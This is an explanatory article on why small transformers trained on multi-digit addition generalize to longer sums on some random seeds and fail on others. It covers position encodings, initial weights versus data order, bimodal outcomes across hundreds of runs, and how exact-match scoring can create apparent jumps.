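# Fragility and Seed Sensitivity of Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers

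## What is length generalization in arithmetic, and what differs between two training runs?

Length generalization is correct performance on inputs longer than any the model saw in training. In arithmetic, the usual test is addition. Researchers train a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, on sums of up to, say, 40 digits and then give it sums of 60, 80 or 100 digits. Some of these experiments succeed surprisingly well. But two copies of a model, trained with identical settings on the same kind of sums, can perform very differently on long numbers even if their training runs differ only in the random choices made in each run.

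The school method of addition works for numbers of any length, so anyone who can use it to add 40-digit numbers can also add 100-digit numbers, apart from slips. If a transformer extends to long sums on some training runs but not on others, this raises the question of whether it learned that method or only an approximation tied to the lengths it saw in training.

Nothing in principle prevents a transformer from generalizing to longer inputs. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Hattie Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) points out that a transformer with fixed weights (the numbers that training adjusts) computes a function on inputs of any length, if we ignore how it keeps track of positions. If that function is correct at every length, the model generalizes.

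### How a transformer reads and writes a sum

Before a transformer processes text, a program splits it into units called tokens. Small arithmetic models usually get one token per digit. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), for example, 349 becomes three tokens, and "+" and "=" are one token each. Commercial language models often split numbers into larger pieces, which can affect their accuracy. GPT-5 (2025) gets digits in groups of three, and Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-rithmetic* that it added long numbers more accurately when their length was a multiple of three.

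Most of the arithmetic models are decoder-only, which means that they predict one token at a time and that each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. Given 5 7 + 6 8 =, a trained model predicts 1. That 1 is added to the input, and the model predicts 2, then 5, then an end marker. The model can use the earlier digits when it predicts each later one, but it cannot go back to correct them.

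Attention passes information between tokens. *KERPLE* (Chi, Ramadge and colleagues, 2022) describes the calculation. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and computes three more vectors from it: a query, a key and a value. It scores a pair of tokens by multiplying the query of one with the key of the other, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average the values. If one score is far above the rest, the average is nearly that one token's value, so attention can work as a lookup. For example, the step that writes the tens digit can fetch the 5 and the 6. Each separate lookup mechanism is called an attention head. The main addition model in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (Yongchao Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2024) had six layers with eight heads each and 25 million learned weights, which is very small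 by present standards.

The attention score does not depend on the tokens' positions. Attention alone cannot distinguish 57 from 75, which contain the same two tokens, so the model needs position information from another source.

### Three ways to write 57 + 68 = 125

| Layout | What the model reads | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57+68= | 125 |
| Reversed | 750+860= | 521 |
| Reversed, with index hints | a7b5c0+a8b6c0= | a5b2c1 |

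In the standard layout, the model writes the digit with the largest place value first, and that digit can depend on every column to its right. In 499 + 501 = 1000, the tens and hundreds columns each sum to nine, so a carry from the units passes through both (a carry chain). Changing 501 to 500 removes the carry, and the answer becomes 999, with every digit different.

Reversed format puts the units digit first, in both the operands and the answer. The extra zeros in the table make room for a final carry. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) notes that each reversed answer digit depends on only three inputs, the two operand digits in its column and the incoming carry. The carry isn't written in the text, but the model can recover it. In the example, the units column is 7 + 8 = 15, so the model writes 5. Since 5 is smaller than 7, the column must have produced a carry. If the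 two operand digits sum to nine, the model can still tell from the digit it wrote, which is 9 if no carry came in and 0 if one did.

Index hints are marker symbols placed before the digits, so that digits of equal place value share a marker. Hattie Zhou et al. (2023), who introduced the hints, reversed only the answer, so that 54 + 37 = 91 becomes a5b4+a3b7>b1a9. After writing "b" in the answer, the model can find the earlier b's and read the digits that follow them, 4 and 7. Yongchao Zhou et al. (2024) reversed the operands as well. For each sum, they drew a stretch of consecutive symbols at random from an ordered set of 102, so the model sees all the symbols in training even though no training sum needs more than 41. The size of the set also limits the length of the test sums, because there aren't enough markers for numbers much longer than 100 digits.

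### Finding the digits, then adding them

Yongchao Zhou et al. (2024) split addition into two subtasks: identifying the right pair of digits, and adding them together with the incoming carry. The second subtask has only 200 cases (ten digits times ten digits times two possible carries), and short sums cover them all. Zhou et al. locate the main difficulty in identifying the right pair, which requires looking further back as the numbers get longer. In the reversed layout without hints, if each padded operand has n digits, the two digits needed for any step of the answer are n and 2n + 1 tokens behind the last token. Training on numbers of up to 40 digits (41 with the padding) covers distances only up to 41 and 83, while adding 100-digit numbers requires distances of 101 and 203.

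Much larger models also make mistakes in these two subtasks. Bie and colleagues gave several commercial models 100 sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. They looked for two kinds of error: answers that fit the sum with one operand shifted sideways, and answers that first go wrong at a borderline carry, where the model carried out of a column that sums to 9 or failed to carry out of one that sums to 10. Together these accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Newer models have since replaced all three. Even at the time, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code did much better, because it usually computed the sum with a short program.

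### Position encodings

A position encoding is the mechanism that tells a transformer where each token stands. Six names recur in the work on addition.

- Absolute encoding gives each position a vector of its own and adds it to the token's vector. In the learned version, on which *Position Coupling* (2024) focuses, training sets these vectors, and Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, note that such a model has no vector for a position it never saw. Hattie Zhou et al. (2023) got around this by shifting the training examples along the model's input window, so that every position received some training.
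- Rotary encoding (RoPE) rotates queries and keys by an angle proportional to their position. The effect is that a pair's score depends on the distance between the tokens. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, call it the industry standard for large language models.
- KerpleLog, the logarithmic variant from Chi and colleagues, subtracts a penalty from the score that grows with the logarithm of the distance. Training sets the two numbers that control its size and shape.
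- FIRE, from Li, You and colleagues (2023), in *Functional Interpolation for Relative Positions Improves Long Context Transformers*, adds a learned correction to the score. A very small network computes it from the distance divided by the position of the token doing the lookup, after a logarithm of both. That ratio stays between 0 and 1 however long the input gets.
- NoPE is no position encoding at all. It can work in decoder-only models because the first token can attend to one token, the second to two, and so on, and Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that a first layer can recover the position from this.
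- Randomized positions are an add-on to the other encodings, from Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*. For a training input of 40 tokens, their method draws 40 different numbers between 1 and 2,048, sorts them and uses them as the positions. The order survives, the exact spacing does not, and large position numbers are no longer new at test time.

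A longer sum introduces both new positions and new distances between tokens, and either can cause errors. Nevermann and Gros isolated the effect of distance by keeping the input at 256 tokens and training models to copy a string after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens. Accuracy fell at other delays, even though the models had seen every position in training. The best position encoding for long sums also depends on the layout of the sum.

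### How researchers score a model

The training length is the largest number of digits per operand in the training data. Test sums up to that length are in-distribution, even if those particular sums are new to the model, and longer ones are out-of-distribution. The extension ratio is the longest length solved to a stated accuracy, divided by the training length. The best of ten models that Yongchao Zhou et al. (2024) trained on operands of up to 40 digits solved more than 98% of 100-digit sums, an extension ratio of 2.5.

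Accuracy here means exact match, the share of test problems in which every output digit is correct. This is a strict measure for long answers. If a model gets each digit right 99.9% of the time, independently, it will get about 90% of 101-digit answers right. At 99% per digit, it will get only 36% right. Part of any decline with length therefore comes from having more digits to get wrong. Bie and colleagues found that the carry errors of their large models fit roughly this pattern, with an independent chance of failure at each borderline carry.

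### What can differ between two runs

A run is one complete training of a model from a set of random choices. A seed is the number that fixes those choices by starting the random number generator. Researchers may use one seed for all the choices or separate seeds for different ones.

Two training runs can differ in their initial weights, which are random, and in the order of their data. Order matters because training adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. The examples themselves may also differ. Yongchao Zhou et al. (2024) generated 30 million training sums across all lengths up to 40 digits, and Hattie Zhou et al. (2023) drew new ones for every batch. Since there are about 10^80 pairs of 40-digit numbers, two runs with different samples will share almost no long sums. Random index hints and randomized positions add further randomness. Dropout, which switches off a random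 part of the network at each training step, is another common source of variation, but the main experiments of Yongchao Zhou et al. (2024) did not use it, so it cannot explain the spread in their results.

The last source of variation is the hardware. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, the order of the additions can vary, and rounding makes the result depend on the order. No seed controls this. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) could turn this variation off in the software library they tested, but doing so reduced speed by about 15%. The differences are tiny, but training magnifies them. When they changed a single weight of an image classifier by the smallest amount the computer can represent, the altered copy had 41% accuracy after three passes through the data, and the original had 31%. Both ended near 90%. Over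 many such runs, the one-weight change produced about as much variation in the final models as any other source. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that weights on graphics processors diverged within 100 steps even when everything else in training was held constant, while runs on an ordinary processor could be made to agree.

How much hardware noise matters probably varies from case to case. *The FID Lottery* (2026) describes 24 retrainings of an image generator from the same seeds and attributes the variation between ordinary runs to the intended random draws, not to rounding. Studies agree more that the sources of variation overlap and do not simply add up. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss (the error that training minimizes) of a small language model had a standard deviation of 0.0082 across runs when both initial weights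 and data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights did, and 0.0072 when only the order did. These figures are rough because each condition had five models, but fixing one seed and varying the other evidently removes little of the spread.

Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, conclude that a model's performance is a distribution, not a single value. They trained image and forecasting models 100 times per experiment, whereas most studies use three to ten runs. None of these studies of randomness covers arithmetic, and most of them test models on data like the training data. In Summers and Dinneen's image classifier, all the sources of randomness together gave a standard deviation of about a quarter of a percentage point, but results on long addition vary more between runs.

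### Why agreement on short sums leaves long sums open

The training sums are all short, so they can't distinguish a model that adds correctly at any length from one that adds correctly up to 40 columns and then drops its carries. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that score equally well on data like the training data. Arbitrary choices such as the seed then determine which model it returns, and the models may behave quite differently on other kinds of data. They found underspecification in image recognition, medical prediction and language processing.

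*A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* (2025) analyzes an idealized attention model trained on inputs of a single length T. Under some conditions, the model's weights can shift in a way that changes its output at length L by a(T − L)/(T − 1), where a can be any number. The change is zero at L = T, so it doesn't affect the training loss. With T = 11, the output is off by a at length 21 and by 2a at length 31. Adding training examples of a second length would expose this particular error. Mixing lengths also helps in practice. Hattie Zhou et al. (2023) saw no generalization on a counting task when all the training sequences had the same length.

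But training on mixed lengths does not close the gap, because a model can also have very small errors that only become noticeable at large positions. Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, studied one-layer transformers that must return the symbol at a named position, a task similar to finding the right digit to add, but simpler. The share of weight settings that solve this task exactly at length n shrinks in proportion to 1/n³, so doubling the length cuts it to an eighth. One of the errors responsible grows with the square of the position, so it is a hundred times larger at position 500 than at position 50. Models trained on lengths up to 51 averaged 60% accuracy at ten times that length, where guessing gives 50%.

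Yongchao Zhou et al. (2024) trained ten addition models with FIRE position encodings on the same data in the same order, changing only the initial weights. All ten reached a training loss close to zero and added numbers of up to 40 digits perfectly, but their accuracy on longer numbers varied widely.

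## How much do addition results change with the random seed?

The same training procedure can produce one model that adds nearly all pairs of 100-digit numbers correctly and another that adds almost none. Yongchao Zhou et al. (2024) reached over 98% accuracy at 100 digits in the best of ten runs. They excluded two runs from their error analysis at this length because those runs had accuracy close to zero.

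Every run used FIRE with randomized positions and sums in reversed format with index hints, and only the random choices differed. For each training sum, Zhou et al. picked a length uniformly from 1 to 40 digits and drew two random operands to fit. They trained each model for 50,000 steps, with 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, and tested it on 1,000 sums at every length. Testing on 1,000 sums estimates a model's accuracy to within about three percentage points, so the choice of test sums can't explain the difference between near zero and 98%.

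### Ten runs on the same data

The ten FIRE runs that differed only in their initial weights had indistinguishable training losses by step 10,000, a fifth of the way through training. All ten were also perfect on short sums, so neither measure could have identified the run that could add 100-digit numbers. Zhou et al. note that this disagrees with earlier work, which had found that a model's loss on familiar data reliably predicted its performance on unfamiliar data.

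They published the results as one curve per run, without a table of accuracies, so the extremes are better documented than the runs in between. Ten runs are also too few to estimate reliably how often training fails. If two of the ten fail, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 3% to 56%. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) has since trained models from hundreds of seeds on a similar addition task, which shows the distribution of results much more clearly.

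FIRE probably doesn't cause the spread. Zhou et al. also did ten runs each with RoPE, KerpleLog and no position encoding, and concluded that the inconsistency had little to do with the encoding, although the best single run used FIRE.

### Accuracy on long sums also changes during training

Zhou et al. tracked accuracy during training on sums of 30, 50, 70 and 90 digits. At 30 digits, within the training range, accuracy was nearly perfect early on. On the longer sums, it fluctuated considerably between checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Encodings other than FIRE were especially volatile, and some runs improved suddenly on long sums while nothing changed at 30 digits. With FIRE, accuracy at 90 digits rose more steadily, but Zhou et al. also report fluctuations for the ten FIRE runs, so those runs presumably improved overall with ups and downs along the way.

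If a model's accuracy swings between checkpoints, part of the gap between two seeds at step 50,000 comes from where each run was in its swings. The weights were also still changing when training stopped, because the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights, had only fallen to a tenth of its peak. Averaging each run's accuracy over, say, its last ten checkpoints would remove much of this effect. Timing alone seems unlikely to explain a gap between near zero and 98%, but it could explain smaller gaps.

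Nearly all the later checkpoints are perfect on short sums, so short sums don't help in choosing among them. Finding the best one requires testing on long sums, and the results then no longer give a fair estimate of the model's accuracy on lengths that weren't used to select it.

### Is it the initial weights or the order of the data?

Zhou et al. also trained 15 models, pairing each of three sets of initial weights with each of five data orders. Accuracy varied considerably between data orders even when the initial weights were the same, but with some initial weights the order made very little difference. Zhou et al. compared this to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a small subnetwork that could have learned the task equally well by itself, and suggested that some initial weights are a "lucky weight ticket" for length generalization.

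A standard way to analyze such a grid is to write the accuracy of the model with initial weights i and data order j as a sum of four parts:

accuracy(i, j) = average + W(i) + D(j) + R(i, j)

W(i) is how far the average result for initial weights i, taken over the five data orders, is above or below the overall average. D(j) is the same difference for data order j, with the average taken over the three sets of weights. R(i, j) is the remainder, which includes any interaction, where particular weights suit a particular order, and any noise that no seed controls, such as rounding on graphics processors. Separating interaction from noise would take repeated runs with both seeds fixed, and here there is only one run per combination. The noise may well matter, since *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) describes an early "chaotic" phase of training in which even tiny disturbances make otherwise identical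 runs diverge.

The ten runs with a single data order are one column of a larger grid of this kind, so we can't use them to separate W from R. Their outcomes changed with the initial weights, but this doesn't show that some weights are good in general, because the best run's weights might have done badly with another data order.

The 15-run grid is better suited to that question, but it has only three sets of initial weights. Suppose the initial weights make no difference, and every run has the same chance p of doing well at 100 digits. The chance that all five runs from a given set of weights do well is p^5, and the chance that this happens for at least one of the three sets is 1 − (1 − p^5)^3. This is 9% if p is 50%, 42% if p is 70%, and 70% if p is 80%. So unless failures are common, a grid of this size would often contain a set of weights that looks lucky by chance. Weights that usually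 give good models will also seem insensitive to the data order because of a ceiling effect. Accuracies of 98% and 99.9% look almost the same on a graph, even though the first model makes twenty times as many errors.

A stronger test would train the weights that look lucky on many new data orders. Yang and Park (2026) did something similar in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, though not for addition. They trained 278 small transformers on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, and then trained each model further on a new task about angles. The test examples combined cities from two groups that the new training examples had kept apart. Test accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, although the models' losses after the first stage of training were all within 5% of each other.

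Yang and Park then took the initial weights and data orders from ten runs and trained a model with every combination. A run's original score did not predict how well its initial weights did with the other nine data orders, or how well its data order did with the other initial weights. For this task at least, success depended on the combination of the two. The grid again had only one run per combination, so some of the apparent effect of the pairing may be noise.

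*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) also compares the influence of initial weights and data order outside arithmetic, using five sets of weights and three data orders. The comparison used only three of the sets of weights, picked at random, because the gap between the best and worst runs tends to be larger among five runs than among three. For the same reason, the grid of Zhou et al., which has more data orders than sets of weights, tends to make the order look more important. With three of each, weights and order had a similar influence on unfamiliar inputs. Either could change accuracy by more than 90 percentage points in the most extreme cases, and neither affected accuracy on familiar inputs.

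The addition results therefore support the claim that both random choices matter. The lucky ticket is a reasonable guess, but three sets of weights are too few to establish it, and the larger grid from a different task is evidence against it.

### Regularization, model size and training length

Regularization, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely, is an obvious way to try to make training more reliable. Zhou et al. tested two common forms. The first, weight decay, shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. Moderate settings of 0.1 and 0.3 made good length generalization a little more likely, but runs with about 80% accuracy at 100 digits also occurred at settings as low as one millionth and as high as 1. The second, dropout, switches off part of the network at random during training. Dropping 20% severely damaged length generalization, while the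 results for 10% and no dropout did not differ by a statistically significant amount. They concluded that regularization can reduce the variation modestly but can't make length generalization reliable.

Zhou et al. normally did five runs per setting, so these comparisons could easily have missed a useful effect. If a new setting raised the success rate from 50% to 80%, it would still match or do worse than the original setting in about a quarter of comparisons with five runs each.

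Model size had no consistent effect. Zhou et al. compared models with 2, 5, 25 and 268 million weights. The largest did slightly better than the 25-million-weight model when the training length was 10 or 20. At training lengths of 30 and 40, it did better with RoPE and KerpleLog but worse with FIRE or with no position encoding. With FIRE and a training length of 40, the 5-million-weight model reached 80% on 100-digit sums and beat the largest model. The smallest model did best at a training length of 10 but deteriorated on longer sums. Results varied about as much for the larger models as for the smaller ones. All these models are very small by current standards, so the comparison doesn't rule out an effect at much larger sizes.

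Training length made the biggest difference:

| Training length (digits) | Training sums | Longest sums added well | Extension ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 120 million | 10 digits | 1.0 |
| 20 | 60 million | 25 digits | 1.25 |
| 30 | 40 million | 45 digits | 1.5 |
| 40 | 30 million | 100 digits | 2.5 |

The ratio itself increases, so each additional ten digits of training brought a larger gain than the previous ten. The models trained on shorter sums had more examples to learn from, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain their poor results. The last row may be an underestimate because the tests stopped at 100 digits, about as far as the index hints reach.

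The underlying graphs show the best of five runs, so the jump from 1.5 to 2.5 could be partly due to luck. If one run in ten with a training length of 30 could handle 100-digit sums, all five runs would fail at them 59% of the time. Training on longer sums might raise the length limit for every run, or it might make rare successes more common. A graph of the best runs would look much the same in both cases.

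### Longer practice on related tasks

Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, found another way to extend addition to longer numbers, and their results also depended on the seed. They trained six-layer transformers with RoPE on reversed addition of up to 16 digits, mixed with related tasks on numbers of up to 32 digits. One experiment used two related tasks, adding each column while ignoring carries and marking where the carries occur. Another used subtraction. Each experiment had five runs with the same data but different initial weights.

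Models trained only on addition failed beyond 16 digits. When models were also trained on a related task, the best runs could often add numbers as long as the longest ones in that task, but other runs with the same data could not. As a check, Cai and colleagues replaced the related task with one that used the same layout but only required copying the first operand, and this did not help with addition.

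This experiment narrows down the possible causes of the variation. Sums of 17 to 32 digits are longer than any sums in training, but the model has already seen the positions and distances they involve, because the related tasks have the same layout and reach 32 digits. If unfamiliar positions were the only problem, all five runs should have managed this range. Evidently a model can process long numbers for one task and still fail to apply that ability to another, depending partly on the seed.

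Accuracy also depends on when training stops. On sums of up to 16 digits, it rose quickly and stayed high. Between 17 and 32 digits it kept fluctuating during training, and beyond 32 it remained low. Cai and colleagues attribute the differences between runs entirely to the initial weights, since the data were the same. This is probably too strong, because rounding on the graphics cards they used may also have contributed. Only repeated runs from the same initial weights could show how much.

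They also had some success with pretrained models. They took checkpoints of SmolLM-360M, a small language model, from different stages of its pretraining on text and code, and trained each one on short reversed sums. Later checkpoints generalized to longer sums, even though the original model could hardly do the task. This gain in accuracy on long sums doesn't necessarily mean a smaller difference between seeds, because a method could raise the average and leave the spread just as wide.

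### Earlier networks had the same problem

Researchers had seen unstable results in arithmetic well before 2024. Fujisawa and Kanai (2022), in *Logical Tasks for Measuring Extrapolation and Rule Comprehension*, trained a transformer with 3.2 million weights ten times, using different seeds, on sums in which both operands lay between 500 and 1,500. They tested it on operands between 0 and 2,500, excluding the training region. Average accuracy was 13.45%, with a standard deviation of 3.26 points. Their plots show that the sums a model could solve changed from seed to seed even though the accuracies were fairly similar, so two models with the same score can have learned different things.

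These sums had new values, but the operands were no longer than those in training, so this was not strictly a test of length generalization. The models were also unreliable on familiar sums, where they averaged 86%. Fujisawa and Kanai say their result agrees with a 2021 report by Nogueira, Jiang and Lin that transformers behaved unstably on additions outside the training range. Nogueira and colleagues also found that marking each digit's place value, a precursor of index hints, allowed a transformer to add longer numbers.

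The most thorough early work on seeds concerned the Neural GPU, a network without attention that Kaiser and Sutskever introduced in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (2015). It places the whole input in a grid of memory cells and updates each cell from its neighbors once per input symbol, so longer problems get more computation. After training on binary numbers of up to 20 bits, the best models added and multiplied 2,000-bit numbers with no observed errors. This is an extension ratio of 100, compared with the 2.5 that Zhou et al. reached with a transformer nine years later.

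But each of these results was the best of 729 runs. Many of the models could handle 40 or even 200 bits, but usually only a few made no errors at 2,000. The runs also differed in six training settings, including the learning rate and the amount of dropout, so the seed was only part of the reason for the differences between them. Kaiser and Sutskever found that averaging the outputs of five models almost always gave perfect results on binary tasks, which suggests that the models tended to make different mistakes.

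Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) measured the effect of the seed more directly in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*. They trained each version of the network with about 15 seeds on each of 13 tasks and counted a run as a success if it solved more than 99% of test problems much longer than those in training. The smallest standard version succeeded in 41% of runs, and two larger ones in 53%. Over the same range of sizes, the share of runs that mastered the training problems rose from 70% to 100%, so every run of the largest version learned the short problems but only about half the runs generalized to longer ones.

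Dropout raised the success rate by six or seven points, much less than the 2015 results had suggested. Most of the other changes that Price and colleagues tried made a difference of ten points or less. Each of their figures comes from nearly 200 runs, and they remarked that nobody could detect effects of this size without that many. Most of the transformer results come from five runs per setting, which could reveal only very large effects.

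This kind of seed dependence can be avoided. In *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, Freivalds and Liepins (2017) redesigned the network and reported that all their trained models had less than 1% error on inputs 100 times longer than those in training. The new version also learned binary multiplication in 800 steps, compared with 30,000 for the original.

### Failures that random test sums rarely reveal

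Price and colleagues found Neural GPUs that were right on more than 99% of long random sums but failed when a carry had to pass through many columns. They trained a decimal addition model with 1,121 different seeds and measured how long a carry chain had to be before each model was wrong more than half the time. For 94% of the models, the limit was between 7 and 9 columns. Another 5.5% had limits of at least 33, and the highest was 112. If the trend at the upper end of this distribution continued, finding a model that could carry through 1,000 columns would take about 200 million training runs.

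Including sums with long carry chains in the training data helped to a limited extent. The training numbers had 20 digits, and models trained this way could usually carry through 20 columns but not 30. They seem to have learned to handle chains as long as those in their training data, but not that a carry can continue indefinitely.

Multiplication models had trouble with very regular inputs. They could multiply 2 by 2, but even a model that was nearly perfect on random 100-digit numbers could get this problem wrong when each 2 had 99 leading zeros. One model failed on 38 of the 100 pairs of single digits written this way. Models from different seeds failed on different pairs, so averaging several models could fix these errors. Averaging could not fix the errors on long carries, because all the models failed on those. Comparing seeds can therefore reveal errors that vary between runs, but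 not errors that every run makes.

In *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025) trained a small network that moves around a grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time. It learned from complete records of a correct program's steps, which are much more informative than finished sums. After training on 225 examples of decimal addition with at most three digits, it made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 2,450 digits, at which point the computer ran out of memory. The tests included numbers made of one repeated digit, which Papazov and colleagues had found to be the hard cases. They describe their method as more robust than the Neural GPU, but it's hard to judge how much the seed still matters because they report only the best trained model for each task.

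Zhou et al. tested on sums of random numbers, which rarely contain long carry chains. A carry passes through a column only when the column's digits sum to nine, which happens one time in ten, so only about four in every million random 100-digit sums have a carry that passes through seven or more columns. A test of 1,000 sums has about a 0.4% chance of including even one. A transformer that lost every carry after six columns would therefore score almost 100% on such a test, about the same as one that added correctly.

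## Do training runs split into successes and failures?

Training runs often split into successes and failures in the largest set of addition experiments so far. Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of models of each size for *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, released in February 2025 and revised a year later. Some models of a given size solved many sums longer than those in training, others solved almost none, and relatively few fell in between. Statisticians call a distribution with two separate clusters bimodal. The ten runs of Yongchao Zhou et al. (2024) suggested such a split, but ten runs are too few to distinguish two clusters from one wide spread.

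### Hundreds of runs for each model size

Zhao and colleagues studied two tasks. The first was reversed addition with index hints. They trained 200 models of each size at a length of 35 digits and tested them at 40. Each seed set both the initial weights and the order of the data. The second task was counting, where a model given 5 and 9, for example, has to write 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. For this task they used 250 seeds per size, trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers, and tested on sequences of 60.

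All the models were decoder-only transformers with RoPE. Zhao and colleagues varied the width by training six-layer models with 1 to 12 attention heads per layer, and the depth by training eight-head models with 1 to 12 layers. They scored each model on 64,000 test problems, so the sampling error in its accuracy is less than half a percentage point.

Having 200 runs also makes the estimated failure rate much more precise. If 40 of 200 runs fail, the 95% confidence interval is about 15% to 26%, far narrower than if two of ten fail.

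For each model size, Zhao and colleagues plotted a histogram of the runs' accuracy. The smallest addition models formed a single peak near zero. Many larger sizes had two peaks, one low and one high, and the high peak gained runs as the models grew. Some addition runs still failed at the largest sizes, but on the counting task the failing group disappeared in the largest models.

### Why a typical run can jump while the average rises gradually

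Suppose that failing runs have 2% accuracy and successful runs have 80%. If s is the share of runs that succeed, then

average accuracy = s × 80% + (1 − s) × 2%

The average rises in proportion to s. The most common outcome, which statisticians call the mode, stays at 2% until the successful runs form the taller peak, and then it jumps to 80%:

| Share of runs that succeed | Average accuracy | Most common accuracy |
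|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | 2% |
| 45% | 37% | 2% |
| 60% | 49% | 80% |

These numbers are invented, but the addition results have the same pattern. The most common accuracy rose abruptly at a certain width or depth, while the average accuracy and the success rate rose more gradually. Zhao and colleagues counted a run as successful here if its accuracy at 40 digits was above 20%. The average accuracy of the successful runs also rose gradually. The main exception was the step from two layers to three, where the results changed suddenly.

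The split matters because researchers usually train one model of each size and draw a curve through the results. If one model comes from the failing cluster and the next from the successful one, the curve jumps, even though the chance of success may have risen by only a few percentage points. Zhao and colleagues found some seeds for which accuracy improved steadily with model size and others for which it jumped. They note that a seed produces unrelated initial weights in models of different sizes, so each curve is a series of separate draws. With 250 such series on the counting task, both shapes were likely to appear.

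They also say that the result of a single run, or the average of a few, is likely to be close to the most common outcome. That is reasonable for a single run but doubtful for an average. At a success rate of 50%, five runs all land in the same cluster only 6% of the time. Otherwise their average falls between the clusters, where few individual runs land.

### The smallest models that succeed

Below a certain size, none of the addition models generalized. To find that size, Zhao and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance to compare the accuracies at each size with those of the largest model. When two sets have the same number of runs, one can calculate this distance by ranking each set by accuracy, pairing runs of the same rank, and taking the square root of the average squared difference in accuracy.

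The distance dropped sharply at three layers in the depth series and at two heads in the width series. Zhao and colleagues interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity for the task. The first successful runs appeared at sizes where most runs still failed, and they already formed a separate high-accuracy cluster, so accuracy did not rise gradually as models approached the minimum size. Counting also had a minimum depth. Single-layer models were nearly perfect at the training length, but all of them failed on sequences of 60 numbers, however wide they were.

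The size effect is more certain than the exact thresholds. Zhao and colleagues also list two-layer models among those with the clearest split on addition, which is hard to reconcile with a minimum of three layers. If none of 200 runs succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5%, so a model below the supposed minimum might be able to represent a solution that training very rarely finds.

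### Why wider models can count less accurately on average

On the counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose as the models became wider. The successful runs, which Zhao and colleagues defined here as those with at least 50% accuracy, improved throughout. But over part of the range, the success rate fell enough to lower the average. For example, if the success rate drops from 80% to 60% while successful runs improve from 85% to 95%, and failing runs score zero, the average falls from 68% to 57%.

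This calculation locates the decline but doesn't explain why wider models failed more often. The study's 2024 workshop version, *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, had already found that depth affected the chance of success and width affected the accuracy of the successful runs.

### Could exact match create the split?

Exact match gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit, so it can turn small differences between models into large ones. Suppose a model gets each digit right with probability q, and errors in different digits are independent. The chance that the first two digits are both right is q × q, and each further digit multiplies it by q again. For an answer of n digits,

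accuracy = q^n

| Accuracy per digit (q) | Exact match, 40 digits | Exact match, 100 digits |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.5% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 67% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 96% | 90% |

The formula also implies that 96% accuracy per digit would be enough to reach the 20% cutoff for a successful run at 40 digits.

This effect is central to a wider dispute about large language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) described abilities that were missing in smaller models and appeared suddenly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. If accuracy per token improves smoothly with model size, exact match on a long answer stays near zero at first and then rises steeply.

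They tested this on four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion weights, using sums of two 4-digit numbers and products of two 2-digit numbers. Exact-match accuracy rose sharply with model size. But when they scored the same outputs by how many tokens they would have to insert, delete or replace to correct each answer, the scores improved gradually. With more test problems, they also found that small models that had seemed unable to do the tasks could solve a few of them.

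Others have found jumps that better scoring does not remove. The 2022 paper had already tried partial-credit measures on three tasks, and the jumps remained. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on two multiple-choice exams by the probability they gave to the correct choice instead of by accuracy. Performance still rose sharply once a model's loss in pretraining (its initial training on general text) fell below a certain level.

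*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects to part of the evidence from Schaeffer and colleagues. To find jumps in a large collection of tests, they divided the range of a model family's scores by the median step between neighboring sizes, and counted a jump only if the result was at least 100. A family that scores 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% has a range of 85 points and a median step of 10, so its result is only 8.5 despite the obvious jump at the end. Schaeffer and colleagues said only that some reported jumps were artifacts, and a survey from October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models*, still describes the suddenness as contested.

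Most of that dispute concerns differences between model sizes, but the same argument applies to differences between seeds. Suppose many runs have per-digit error rates between 1 in 10,000 and 9 in 10, the rate for pure guessing, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale so that each tenfold range is equally common. These error rates have no clusters, but on 40-digit answers the formula puts about 31% of the runs below 10% accuracy, 36% above 90%, and only a third in between. Exact match can therefore produce two clusters from a smooth spread, and a histogram of accuracies can't rule this out.

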